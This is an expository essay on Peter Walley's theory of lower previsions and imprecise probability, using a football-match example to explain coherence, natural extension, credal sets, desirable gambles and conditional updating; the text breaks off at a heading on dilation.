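# Peter Walley's theory of lower previsions and imprecise probability

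## What a lower prevision is and how Walley reads it

The theory of lower previsions is a mathematical theory of uncertainty that describes a person's beliefs by the prices at which she would buy and sell uncertain rewards. For each reward, she can name both the most she would pay to get it and the least she would accept to give it up. At prices between these, she commits to neither buying nor selling. Bayesian probability can also start from prices, but it requires the two prices to be equal. Peter Walley, a mathematician who worked at the University of Western Australia, gave the two-price theory its standard form in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

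The book is long and fairly systematic. Miranda outlines its nine chapters in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. The first five cover reasoning and behaviour, consistency rules for prices, a way of extending those prices to new rewards, and the sources of imprecision. The last four cover conditional prices, statistical models and independence.

Walley built much of his theory on the work of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who defined a probability as the price at which someone would bet. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, point out that the key concepts in Walley's book generalise de Finetti's. The statistician C.A.B. Smith took the first step in 1961 by splitting de Finetti's single price for a bet into a buying price and a selling price. In a 1975 research report at the University of Sussex, Peter Williams extended the idea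 to conditional prices and proved that consistent buying prices are always the lowest expectations over some set of probabilities. The report was not published until 2007. In his preface, Walley names all three men, along with Terrence Fine, Jack Good, J.M. Keynes and Glenn Shafer. He departed from de Finetti in some places, in particular by keeping a rule that de Finetti rejected, conglomerability, which ties today's prices to those one would set after learning more.

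### Pricing a football match

Walley uses the example of a football match that the home team will win, draw or lose. These three outcomes make up the possibility space, the set of outcomes of which exactly one will occur. A gamble is a bounded reward whose size depends on the outcome. For example, the gamble X gives a reward of 1 unit if the home team wins, −1 if it draws and 0 if it loses.

The rewards of gambles are measured in utility, on a scale where each additional unit is worth as much as the last. Money does not generally have this property. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, notes that someone might accept a gamble in dollars but refuse the same gamble in thousands of dollars, or accept each of two gambles separately but refuse them together. Money is a good enough approximation when the stakes are small relative to a person's wealth.

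Suppose a fan thinks a win is at least as probable as a draw. Walley takes this to mean that she will give up a unit if there is a draw in return for a unit if there is a win. This trade amounts to accepting X for nothing, so she values X at zero or more. In his example she also thinks that the home team will probably not win, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. Together, the three judgements give her a lower prevision of 0 for X and an upper prevision of 1/4.

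The lower prevision, written $\underline{P}(X)$, is the supremum of the prices she is willing to pay for X. She will therefore pay any price below it, but the theory leaves open what she does at exactly that price. Here she will take X if anyone adds a sum to it, however small. The upper prevision, $\overline{P}(X)$, is the infimum of the prices at which she is willing to sell. She sells at 0.30, so she loses 0.70 after a win, gains 1.30 after a draw and gains 0.30 after a loss. At 0.10 she may buy, sell or do neither, and Walley thinks any of these may be reasonable.

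One of the two functions is enough, because selling X for some price leaves a person in the same position as buying −X for minus that price. This gives the conjugacy relation

$$\overline{P}(X) = -\underline{P}(-X).$$

The fan's lower prevision for −X is −1/4, which is her selling price for X with the sign turned round.

Lower and upper probabilities are the lower and upper previsions of a gamble that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise. The same three judgements give a home win a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 1/2, so the fan will bet on a win at any rate below 1/3 and against it at any rate above 1/2. If a person's buying and selling prices agree on every gamble, she has a linear prevision, which is the expectation under a (finitely additive) probability. If she commits to nothing, her model is vacuous, and her lower and upper previsions for each gamble are its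 smallest and largest possible payoffs. These are −1 and 1 for X, and 0 and 1 for a home win.

Precise probabilities fix every expectation, so with them it hardly matters whether we begin with gambles or with the more familiar probabilities of events. The choice matters when a gamble has two prices. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) uses the football match to show that two people can agree on the upper and lower probability of every event and still disagree about what X is worth.

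### The dispute over a single price

De Finetti's scheme requires much more of the fan. She must name one price for each gamble, then buy or sell at that price in whatever quantity an opponent chooses. In an example from Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, someone who prices a one-euro bet at 70 cents must be as ready to pay 70 cents for it as to take 70 cents and owe the euro if the bet wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on the subject, the scheme assumes that if you are unwilling to buy at a price, you must be happy to sell at it. Smith doubted this, understandably, since many people would decline both sides of a bet on a match between two teams they had never heard of.

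Walley calls the demand for precise probabilities the "Bayesian dogma of precision". His simplest case against it is an urn that you know only to contain coloured balls. You can produce a number for the probability that the first ball drawn will be red, but you have no evidence for choosing that number over nearby ones.

The fan has more information than that, but she still cannot arrive at a single probability without making something up. One popular method is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, roughly the most evenly spread one that fits her judgements. It gives each result 1/3. But a person with no opinion about the match would also get 1/3 for each result, so the method doesn't distinguish the fan's partial knowledge from complete ignorance. I think this is Walley's best example, because it shows that even when the Bayesian uses a principled rule, the result leaves out something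 the fan believes.

Conflict between sources also causes imprecision. If several experts each state a precise price, Walley takes the lowest as the group's buying price and the highest as its selling price. The gap measures how far the experts disagree, which a single average would hide.

Philosophers have made a related point about the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair, and tossed a hundred times, with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A Bayesian may well give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Bayesians reply that one more toss will barely change the first probability but may change the second a lot. This is a fair point about learning, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin today. The gap between buying and selling prices doesn't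 measure weight alone either, since abundant but conflicting evidence can also widen it.

Bayesians have never denied that real opinions are vague. De Finetti said so in 1931, and added that every measured quantity is vague too. Just as physicists reason as if lengths had exact values, he proposed to replace his own "vague, elusive mood" with a fictitious agent who has no trouble grading beliefs. He also thought that reasoning with intervals gave no useful results. Suppose the probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor will cure the patient, given a visit, is between 0.25 and 0.40. Then the probability of a visit and a cure is between 0.20 and 0.38, which tells us little more than the words "fairly doubtful" would. Vicig and Seidenfeld concede that inferences from imprecise probabilities can be very imprecise, though much less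 so in some models than in others.

De Finetti and the American statistician L.J. Savage offered a sharper argument in 1962. In a modern version with euros, a vendor sells 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if an event A occurs, at prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros, and another 100 tickets at the same prices that pay if A does not occur. A buyer whose probability for A is 0.63 buys the first 63 tickets on A and the first 37 against it. She gains 3,581 euros if A occurs and 981 if it does not. A buyer with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 buys only the first 53 tickets on A and the first 27 against it, and gains 3,491 or 891 euros. The precise buyer therefore gains 90 euros more than the imprecise one whether or not A occurs.

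This apparent problem with using two prices depends on why the second buyer stops at 80 tickets. De Finetti and Savage assume that she compares each ticket on its own with buying nothing, and rejects it if its price falls between her buying and selling prices. Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this assumption is wrong because she is choosing among whole bundles of tickets, and no sensible rule lets her pick a bundle that does worse than another in every outcome. She may buy exactly what the precise buyer buys, since the gap between her prices means only that she doesn't have to trade. I find this reply convincing, but it means that two prices alone do not settle what to do, so the theory also needs a rule for choosing.

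Dennis Lindley, a leading British Bayesian, called Walley's book a fine critique but objected that a pair of numbers makes the system more complicated, as quoted in the round-table slides *What are imprecise probabilities good for*. That is true, and whether the complication is worth it depends on how often precise numbers would be misleading.

A common form of the complaint is that two numbers demand twice as much precision as one. If the fan cannot say whether a home win has probability 0.40 or 0.41, she can hardly be expected to know that her buying price stops at exactly 1/3. Walley replies that the two numbers need not be exact and can be outer bounds, as 400 and 300 BC are for Aristotle's lifetime. Someone who gives those two dates does not claim twice as much knowledge as someone who gives one. The fan also did not find 1/3 by introspection, since it follows from three rough comparisons.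 The reply works as long as the model records only some of her dispositions, which Walley thinks is the usual case. If the numbers must mark exactly where her willingness to trade ends, the original problem applies to both of them.

### Trading dispositions or bounds on a hidden probability

Walley reads the two numbers behaviourally, as dispositions to trade. A lower probability of 1/3 for a home win means that the fan will bet on it at rates below 1/3, and the number need not represent anything more. He admits that buying and selling gambles is somewhat artificial, but uses it because it gives the numbers a simple meaning that carries over to other decisions. This reading does not make the prices a matter of taste, and he thinks the evidence may determine them in some problems.

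Many people who first meet an interval read it differently. They suppose that a home win has some true or ideal probability, which we know only to lie between 1/3 and 1/2. Walley calls this the Bayesian sensitivity analysis interpretation, after the practice of repeating a Bayesian analysis with a range of probabilities to see how much the answer changes. De Finetti and Savage held a version of it. They compared the probability to the area of a triangle when we know only its longest and shortest sides. We can only put bounds on the area, but the triangle still has a definite one.

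The mathematics is compatible with both readings. Any consistent lower prevision equals the lowest expectation over a closed convex set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. The sensitivity reading treats the members of that set as candidates for the true distribution. Walley insists that the set is only a mathematical representation, and he calls the sensitivity reading "both misleading and unnecessary" as a general account. It is misleading because in most problems nobody can say what the hidden probability would be. The triangle has an area even if nobody measures it, but if the fan has no disposition to bet on a home win at a rate of 0.41, it is unclear what would make 0.41 her real probability. The reading is unnecessary because trading dispositions already justify the theory's rules. Walley does accept it in the special cases where a precise probability exists but is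 only partly known.

Defenders of the sensitivity analysis reading can keep all of Bayesian theory as the ideal and treat intervals as unfinished work, to be narrowed by more thought or better questioning. They can also keep the textbook definition of independence, on which two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, and apply it to every candidate probability in the set. On the behavioural reading, two events are independent if learning about one would not change a person's upper and lower probabilities for the other. The same assessments can therefore give different numbers in practice, depending on the reading.

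It also matters for Daniel Ellsberg's well-known puzzle, in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both preferences, because it would have to be below 1/3 for the first and above 1/3 for the second. If the interval from 0 to 2/3 merely bounds a probability that the person is committed to settling on, the pattern remains a mistake. If she has no such commitment, her choices make sense because she can compare the bets by their lower probabilities, which are 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue". Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people suspect the urn is rigged, as they often should in real life, and some experiments find the pattern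 less common than its fame suggests.

### Asking people for their prices

Walley's theory concerns how a rational person would price gambles, but it would be of limited use if nobody could state those prices. Three experiments based on football World Cups provide evidence on whether people can.

Walley ran the first experiment in 1982 and reported it in an appendix to his book. Seventeen academics wrote down, with pen and paper, their lower and upper probabilities for the results of matches. To score them, he arranged bets between pairs of participants wherever their stated prices allowed. The two participants in a bet received opposite gambles, which each should have found acceptable and which were equally attractive to both by their own buying prices. The sample was small and included only academics, but the design became the model for the later experiments.

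*The CWI World Cup Competition* (Quaeghebeur, Wesseling and colleagues, 2017) describes a betting competition on the 2014 World Cup that did not ask people for probabilities. Participants instead marked the gambles they found acceptable on a web page, where each dot stood for one gamble on win, draw and loss. An algorithm then looked for a single bet among all the participants in a match. Nobody could lose more than one unit of currency per match, and losers promised to pay the Red Cross or Red Crescent, though no one could make them. Eighty people took part and produced 194 assessments of matches. Only just over 20% of these were complete enough to determine a single probability distribution. The few people who almost always gave complete assessments all lost more than they won.

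Quaeghebeur and colleagues conclude that imprecision is a real part of uncertainty that models should not ignore. The evidence for this is weaker than the 20% figure makes it seem, though the conclusion may be right. Participants found the interface too complex, and about four in five assessments consisted of three marked gambles or fewer. Someone who marks two gambles and stops has given an imprecise assessment, however precise her beliefs are. The software also worked out the consequences of each choice as people clicked, which kept them from accepting combinations that were bound to lose, so the experiment could not show how often they would have done so unaided. On average, a third of those who assessed a match got no bet on it, and they were typically the ones who gave less precise assessments.

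Álvarez-Reyero and Miranda (2023), in *The World Cup Football Revisited*, returned to lower and upper probabilities for the 2022 tournament after finding sets of gambles too hard for non-experts. Their 50 participants made over 2,000 predictions and more than 10,000 bets, with prizes of 50, 40 and 30 euros for the top three. Two players bet on an outcome only when their intervals for it were disjoint. The stake was the distance between the intervals multiplied by the midpoint of the gap. If one player gave a draw 0.2 to 0.3 and another gave it 0.5 to 0.6, the stake was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, and the second player collected if the match was drawn.

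Participants could fill in the numbers, but they found it harder to be consistent. Four were always precise and seven always imprecise, and when people left a gap, it averaged about 0.2. On their results poster, Álvarez-Reyero and Miranda report that 78.5% of predictions avoided sure loss, meaning that no combination of the stated prices was certain to lose money. Only 52.8% met the stronger standard of coherence, under which no stated price can be improved by combining the others. Only seven participants had encountered imprecise probabilities before.

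It is hard to say how much of this was confusion, because the game did not reward honest prices. Someone who stated 0 to 1 for everything would never bet and so could never win a prize, and participants did become more precise as the tournament went on. Honest, precise prices were not safe either. Suppose a player gives the precise and consistent probabilities 0.5 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss. A rival who knows this can state 0.4, 0 and 0, and under the scoring formula the rival then gets 0.02 points after a win or a draw and 0.07 after a loss. Yet anyone who really traded at the rival's prices would sell three bets for 0.4 in total and owe 1 for certain. Some of the 21.5% of predictions that failed the basic test could therefore have been good play.

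## Checking a set of prices and working out what it implies

Suppose a fan states lower probabilities of 0.5 for a home win, 0.4 for a draw and 0.3 for a loss. None of these numbers looks odd by itself, but together they commit her to buying all three bets for just under 1.2 in total. Exactly one of the bets will pay 1, so she loses almost 0.2 whatever the result.

A lower prevision avoids sure loss if no combination of purchases has this result. Formally, for any finite selection of gambles $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that she has priced, and any non-negative quantities $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$,

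$$\sup_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,[X_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(X_i)] \ge 0.$$

Here ω is an outcome, and each bracket is the net result of buying one gamble at its highest buying price. The combined trade must at least break even in some outcome, or come arbitrarily close to breaking even. If the fan buys one of each bet, she loses 0.2 in all three outcomes, so her prices fail this condition.

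A computer can check the prices of many gambles by solving a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) describes a program that chooses how much of each gamble to trade so that the best possible result of the combined trade is as bad as possible. If the prices avoid sure loss, the minimum is 0, which is reached by trading nothing. If they don't, there is no minimum, because doubling the quantities doubles the loss.

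Every linear program has a dual, a second program that gives the same answer. Here the dual is a search for a probability distribution under which none of the accepted trades has a negative expectation. The prices avoid sure loss if and only if such a distribution exists. None exists for the fan's prices, because three probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 cannot add up to 1. Nakharutai and colleagues compared three algorithms for this check and found that the choice hardly matters for small problems. For large ones, their improved version of the primal-dual method was at least three times faster than the alternatives.

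### Coherence

Prices can avoid sure loss and still be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the fan gives a win and a draw lower probabilities of 0.3 each, and a loss an upper probability of 0.8. These prices avoid sure loss, because probabilities of 0.4 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.3 for a loss satisfy all of them. But she will buy the bets on a win and a draw for 0.6 in total, which leaves her 0.4 ahead if the home team wins or draws and 0.6 behind if it loses. Selling a bet on a loss for 0.4 has the same results. She is therefore willing to sell that bet for anything above 0.4, and her stated selling price of 0.8 is too high.

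Coherence excludes such cases. It requires that, for any priced gambles $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_n$ and any non-negative quantities,

$$\sup_{\omega} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,[X_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(X_i)] - \lambda_0\,[X_0(\omega) - \underline{P}(X_0)] \right) \ge 0.$$

Setting $\lambda_0 = 0$ reduces the inequality to the condition for avoiding sure loss. If the inequality fails only with a positive $\lambda_0$, the other purchases already commit her to paying more for $X_0$ than the price she stated. In the example, $X_0$ is the sale of a bet on a loss, and the expression equals −0.4 in every outcome, so the selling price has to move by 0.4.

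Walley gives a quick test for upper and lower probabilities on a list of exclusive outcomes. For each outcome, the upper probability plus the lower probabilities of all the other outcomes must be at most 1, and the lower probability plus the upper probabilities of all the others must be at least 1. The fan's 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 1.4.

The fault can be harder to spot when gambles have several different payoffs. In an example from Miranda, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. He will pay up to 5,000 for the first prize and will sell the second only for more than 6,000. But selling the second for 5,000 leaves him at least as well off, whatever the colour, as buying the first for 5,000, so coherence requires him to lower his selling price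 to 5,000.

Incoherence alone is a much milder fault than a sure loss, because no opponent can use it to make a certain profit. If the fan meant 0.8 only as an outer bound on her selling price, she has missed a consequence of her other prices but hasn't contradicted herself. Many of the incoherent predictions in the 2022 World Cup competition had only this milder fault, and they may show little more than that people did not do the calculations.

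Coherence becomes simpler when a person has priced every gamble in a linear space, meaning a collection that contains all sums and multiples of its members. It is then equivalent to three axioms, for all gambles X and Y and every λ > 0:

- $\underline{P}(X) \ge \inf X$. She will pay any price below the smallest possible payoff.
- $\underline{P}(\lambda X) = \lambda\,\underline{P}(X)$. Her prices do not depend on the unit of utility.
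- $\underline{P}(X+Y) \ge \underline{P}(X) + \underline{P}(Y)$. She will pay at least as much for two gambles together as for each separately.

The last axiom is an inequality because one gamble can hedge another. The fan from the previous section has a lower probability of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for any other result. These add up to 5/6, but the two bets together pay 1 for certain, so together they are worth 1 to her. If the axiom always holds with equality, she has a linear prevision.

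### Deriving new prices

That fan began with three comparisons and no prices. She judged that "not win" is at least as probable as "win", that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. If W, D and L are bets that pay 1 on a win, a draw and a loss respectively, these judgements mean that the gambles D + L − W, W − D and D − L each have a lower prevision of at least 0.

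Natural extension gives the highest price that these commitments oblige her to pay for any other gamble X:

$$\underline{E}(X) = \sup \left\{ \mu : X - \mu \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,[X_i - \underline{P}(X_i)] \text{ for some } \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\}.$$

The inequality must hold in every outcome. Its right-hand side is a combination of trades she already accepts, so she should also accept buying X for μ if that always does at least as well. With finitely many judgements and outcomes, finding the largest μ is a linear programming problem.

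Two thirds of the trade W − D plus one third of D − L gains her 2/3 if the home team wins and costs her 1/3 if it draws or loses. Paying 1/3 for a bet on a win has the same results, so her lower probability for a win is at least 1/3. Her selling price comes from half of D + L − W, which costs her 1/2 after a win and gains her 1/2 otherwise, the same as selling the bet for 1/2.

The gamble W − D is the X of the previous section. Its buying price of 0 follows directly from the second comparison. Selling it for 1/4 gives the same results as combining three quarters of D + L − W with half of D − L.

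The method can also use numbers alongside comparisons. For example, if the fan adds Walley's suggested judgement that a win has a precise probability of 0.4, the probability of a draw must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of a loss between 0.2 and 0.3.

Precise judgements can have imprecise consequences. In *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig imagine a tournament in which three teams play each other once. Someone gives a precise probability to each of the 27 possible combinations of results, but these probabilities determine only that a particular team's probability of winning the tournament is between 0.325 and 0.53, because in five of the combinations the winner depends on goals scored or on a random draw.

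If the stated prices avoid sure loss, natural extension gives the smallest coherent lower prevision on all gambles that is nowhere below them. It doesn't change prices that are already coherent, and it corrects incoherent ones by as little as possible, as with the selling price that fell from 0.8 to 0.4. If the prices incur a sure loss, the formula gives an infinite buying price for every gamble. The fan who lost 0.2 on her three bets would lose 1,000 by making the same trade 5,000 times. Paying 1,000 for a bet that pays at most 1 is no worse than that, so the formula implies that she should accept it. We therefore have to check for sure loss before using natural extension.

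### The same answer from a set of probabilities

We can also find the fan's prices from the probability distributions that fit her comparisons. Let w, d and l be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A distribution fits if w ≤ 1/2 and w ≥ d ≥ l. These distributions make up her credal set, which is a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

The lower prevision of any gamble is its smallest expectation over the set, which always occurs at a corner. A win has probability 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2 at the three corners, so its lower and upper probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. The gamble W − D has expectations of 0, 0 and 1/4, so its lower prevision is 0. These match the prices we got by combining trades, so no other combination could have improved on them.

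Walley and colleagues call combining trades a direct method and searching over probabilities an indirect one. George Boole used an indirect method in 1854, treating the probabilities of the basic outcomes as unknowns and eliminating them one at a time. Walley and colleagues prefer direct methods, which they find simpler in both theory and computation. For a problem as small as the football match, the triangle is probably easier to understand.

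The two methods agree because of the lower envelope theorem. Let $\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})$ be the set of linear previsions that are at least as large as $\underline{P}$ on every priced gamble. The lower prevision is coherent if and only if

$$\underline{P}(X) = \min \{ P(X) : P \in \mathcal{M}(\underline{P}) \}$$

for every gamble X that it prices. Moreover, each coherent lower prevision on all gambles corresponds to exactly one non-empty, closed and convex credal set, and each such set to exactly one coherent lower prevision.

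The easy half of the proof is that every credal set yields coherent prices. The smallest expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the smallest expectations, and the other two axioms are just as quick to check.

With n outcomes, a gamble is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each payoff. If a lower prevision $\underline{P}$ is coherent and defined on all gambles, the axioms imply that the gambles whose lower prevision is at least 0 form a closed convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. If a price μ is above $\underline{P}(Y)$ for some gamble Y, the trade Y − μ has a negative lower prevision, so it lies outside the cone.

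The separating hyperplane theorem gives a flat surface through the origin with the whole cone on one side and Y − μ strictly on the other. The direction perpendicular to this surface assigns a weight to each outcome. None of the weights is negative, because the cone contains every gamble that cannot lose, so we can rescale them to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Every gamble X then has an expectation of at least $\underline{P}(X)$, because X − $\underline{P}(X)$ is in the cone, while Y has an expectation below μ. We can choose μ as close to $\underline{P}(Y)$ as we like, so the smallest expectation of Y over the credal set is $\underline{P}(Y)$.

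For example, the fan need not pay 0.4 for a bet on a win, because the distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) fits all three of her comparisons but gives this purchase an expectation of −1/15.

The theorem still holds with infinitely many outcomes, but the terms "finitely additive" and "closed" need more care. Under a finitely additive probability, the probability that one of finitely many exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, but this need not be true for an infinite sequence of them. For example, every whole number can have probability 0 while the set of all whole numbers has probability 1. The theory has to allow this because coherence only combines finitely many gambles at a time. A credal set is closed if it contains every linear prevision that its members can approximate, to any accuracy, on any finite list of gambles. With finitely many outcomes, this means that the set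 includes its boundary.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision from AI research, generalises credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that, in the finite case, each element of the theory's sets has an offset term as well as a probabilistic part.

### Why the probabilities of events are not enough

Suppose the fan reports only her lower and upper probabilities for the three results, which are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. Someone who tries to reconstruct her credal set from these bounds gets a larger set, with two extra corners.

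| Corner (win, draw, loss) | Fits her comparisons | Fits the event bounds | Expectation of W − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | yes | yes | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | yes | yes | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | no | yes | −1/6 |
| (5/12, 1/4, 1/3) | no | yes | 1/6 |

The lower prevision of W − D is now −1/6 instead of 0. The best that anyone can do with the event bounds is to have her buy a bet on a win for 1/3 and sell a bet on a draw for 1/2. She then receives 1/6 overall for taking on W − D, so she appears to need that payment, although she would in fact accept the gamble for any payment at all.

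The bounds do not capture her judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and no pair of event bounds can express it. Requiring the lower probability of a win to be at least the upper probability of a draw would be much too strong, since hers are 1/3 and 1/2.

Formulas that calculate expectations directly from event probabilities can give wrong answers as well as lose information. Walley considers two fair coin tosses with an unknown connection between them. The expected number of heads is exactly 1, whatever the connection. The Choquet integral, a popular formula, adds the lower probability of at least one head, which is 1/2, to the lower probability of two heads, which is 0, and gives a lower expectation of 1/2. This is too low because no single connection between the tosses makes both of those probabilities as low as possible.

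### Whether a credal set should be convex

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Adding the missing mixtures to a set produces its convex hull and never changes the prices. The expectation of a gamble under a mixture is a weighted average of its expectations under the components, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

Walley illustrates this with the two coin tosses. Suppose someone knows that the second toss always copies the first or always does the opposite, but not which. Her set contains two distributions. If someone else knows nothing about how the tosses are connected, her set also contains every mixture of those two. Both people have the same price for every gamble. Walley concludes that convexity has no behavioural significance as long as behaviour depends on this set alone, though he grants that it can matter when we combine the set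 with others.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object that a mixture may contradict something a person knows. Suppose she knows that tosses of a coin are independent and that the probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. An equal mixture of the two extremes gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. A first head then raises the probability of a second from 0.30 to about 0.43, so the tosses are no longer independent.

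Kyburg and Pittarelli show how an opponent could profit from this. Someone who treats the mixture's odds as fair will pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and will accept $25.50 for a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. If the true probability of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit in dollars from the two trades is 150p − 250p² − 12.5. This is zero at 0.1 and 0.5 and positive in between, and it peaks at $10 when p is 0.3.

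The argument works against someone who picks one mixture and trades at its odds, but Walley's theory does not require that. The lowest expectation of the first ticket is $1 and the highest expectation of the second is $37.50, so a person who follows her lower and upper previsions would refuse both trades. The argument's target is a rule proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which lets a person choose any action that is best under some member of her set. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe an action that falls short of another action under each of two distributions, by 4.38 to 3.56 and by 3.13 to 2.94, but is the best available under an equal mixture of them. Adding the mixtures therefore changes which actions Levi's rule allows.

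### Sets of desirable gambles

Even lower previsions lose some information, because a supremum buying price doesn't show whether a gamble is acceptable at exactly that price. In Walley's 1996 version of the football example, the fan judges a win *more* probable than a draw, whereas in the 1999 version she judges it "at least as probable". Her lower prevision for W − D is 0 in both versions. But she will take the gamble for nothing if she thinks a win is more probable, and may hold out for a tiny payment if she thinks it only at least as probable.

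A more informative model, which Walley came to favour, simply lists the gambles she accepts. He calls such a set of desirable gambles coherent if it satisfies four rules. It includes every gamble that might gain and cannot lose, and excludes every gamble that might lose and cannot gain. It also includes every positive multiple of its members, and the sum of any two of them. Her prices follow from the set $\mathcal{D}$ by the formula

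$$\underline{P}(X) = \sup \{ \mu : X - \mu \in \mathcal{D} \}.$$

Natural extension is easier to describe in this model. We start with the gambles she has judged desirable, add every gamble that might gain and cannot lose, then include all sums and positive multiples. Consistency is also simple to check when there are finitely many outcomes and judgements. A result in *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) shows that it is enough to find one distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability and every judged gamble a positive expectation. For the strict football judgements, probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 meet both conditions.

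Walley suggested in 1999 that these sets, or the equivalent preference orderings, may be the best basis for a general theory of imprecise probability. Their extra detail matters most when updating on an event whose lower probability is zero, because the original prices may not determine the updated ones. He still thought lower previsions were adequate for most applications in which the utilities are known, and they have the advantage of being more like ordinary expectations.

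Neither model can express some either/or judgements. Kyburg and Pittarelli imagine a die that its maker has biased towards 1 at the expense of 2, or vice versa. Someone who knows this should want to swap a bet on one of these numbers for a bet on the other, but she doesn't know which swap to make. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) uses a further extension that can represent her position. Instead of single gambles, she lists sets of gambles that she believes contain at least one desirable gamble, without having to say which.

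## Updating on evidence and choosing between actions

If the fan learns only that the match did not end in a draw, she needs new prices. The conditional lower prevision $\underline{P}(X \mid B)$ is the supremum of the prices she would pay for a gamble X if she learned only that the event B had occurred. Miranda explains that Walley needs a separate rule, the updating principle, to make this equal to the supremum of the prices she would pay today for X in a deal that lapses, with no money changing hands, unless B occurs. Under this principle, her current opinions determine how she should respond to news.

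Let B also stand for the bet that pays 1 if the event B occurs. A deal to buy X for μ that lapses unless B occurs is then the gamble B(X − μ). The fan will accept it at any price below $\underline{P}(X \mid B)$ and has no commitment to accept it above. The conditional lower prevision is therefore the μ that solves

$$\underline{P}(B(X - \mu)) = 0.$$

Walley calls this equation the generalised Bayes rule. It has exactly one solution if B has a positive lower probability. Raising μ by δ lowers her payoff by δ whenever B occurs, so by the third axiom of coherence the left-hand side falls by at least $\delta\,\underline{P}(B)$. That side is at least 0 when μ is X's smallest possible payoff if B occurs, and at most 0 when μ is the largest, so it crosses zero once.

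For the fan, B is "no draw" and X is a bet on a win. With the gamble B(X − μ), she gains 1 − μ after a win, loses μ after a loss and gets nothing after a draw. Its expectations at the three corners of her credal set are (1 − 2μ)/3, (1 − μ)/2 and 1/2 − 3μ/4. The smallest of these is zero when μ is 1/2, so her new lower probability for a win is 1/2. The same calculation for selling the bet gives an upper probability of 1.

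We get the same answer by applying the ordinary Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set and taking the smallest result. At the corners, the probability of a win given no draw is 1/2, 1 and 2/3, so the lower probability is 1/2. The two methods agree whenever P(B) is positive throughout the set, because the expectation of B(X − μ) under a distribution P is P(B)(P(X | B) − μ). The smallest expectation is therefore zero exactly when μ is the smallest value of P(X | B). Dividing one lower probability by another does not work. The fan's lower probabilities for a win and for no draw are 1/3 and 1/2, and their ratio of 2/3 is too high.

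The news has moved the probability of a win from between 1/3 and 1/2 to between 1/2 and 1. The new lower bound is 1/2 because she judges a win to be at least as probable as a loss, and the upper bound is 1 because her judgements allow a loss to have probability 0.

In larger problems a computer can solve the equation by repeated correction. Walley suggests starting from any estimate $\mu_0$ and using

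$$\mu_{n+1} = \mu_n + \frac{2\,\underline{P}(B(X-\mu_n))}{\overline{P}(B)+\underline{P}(B)}.$$

If the fan starts from her old lower probability of 1/3, this gives 0.511 and then 0.499.

### Events with lower probability zero

If B has a lower probability of zero, the equation has many solutions, so the rule doesn't determine a single updated value. The fan's lower probability for a loss is 0. Suppose she also thinks that a one-goal defeat is at least as probable as a heavier one, and she learns that the home team lost. Coherence then lets her choose any lower probability from 0 to 1/2 for a one-goal defeat.

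The most cautious choice is the vacuous one, 0, which ignores her opinion about the case that arose. An alternative, regular extension, applies Bayes' rule to every distribution that gives the event positive probability and ignores the rest. This gives 1/2, and Walley shows that the resulting probabilities are always coherent with the original ones.

A set of desirable gambles can settle the matter directly. If the fan would swap, at no charge, a bet on a heavier defeat for a bet on a one-goal defeat, that swap affects her winnings only if the team loses. She is therefore still committed to it after a loss, which makes her lower probability for a one-goal defeat 1/2.

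### Dilation

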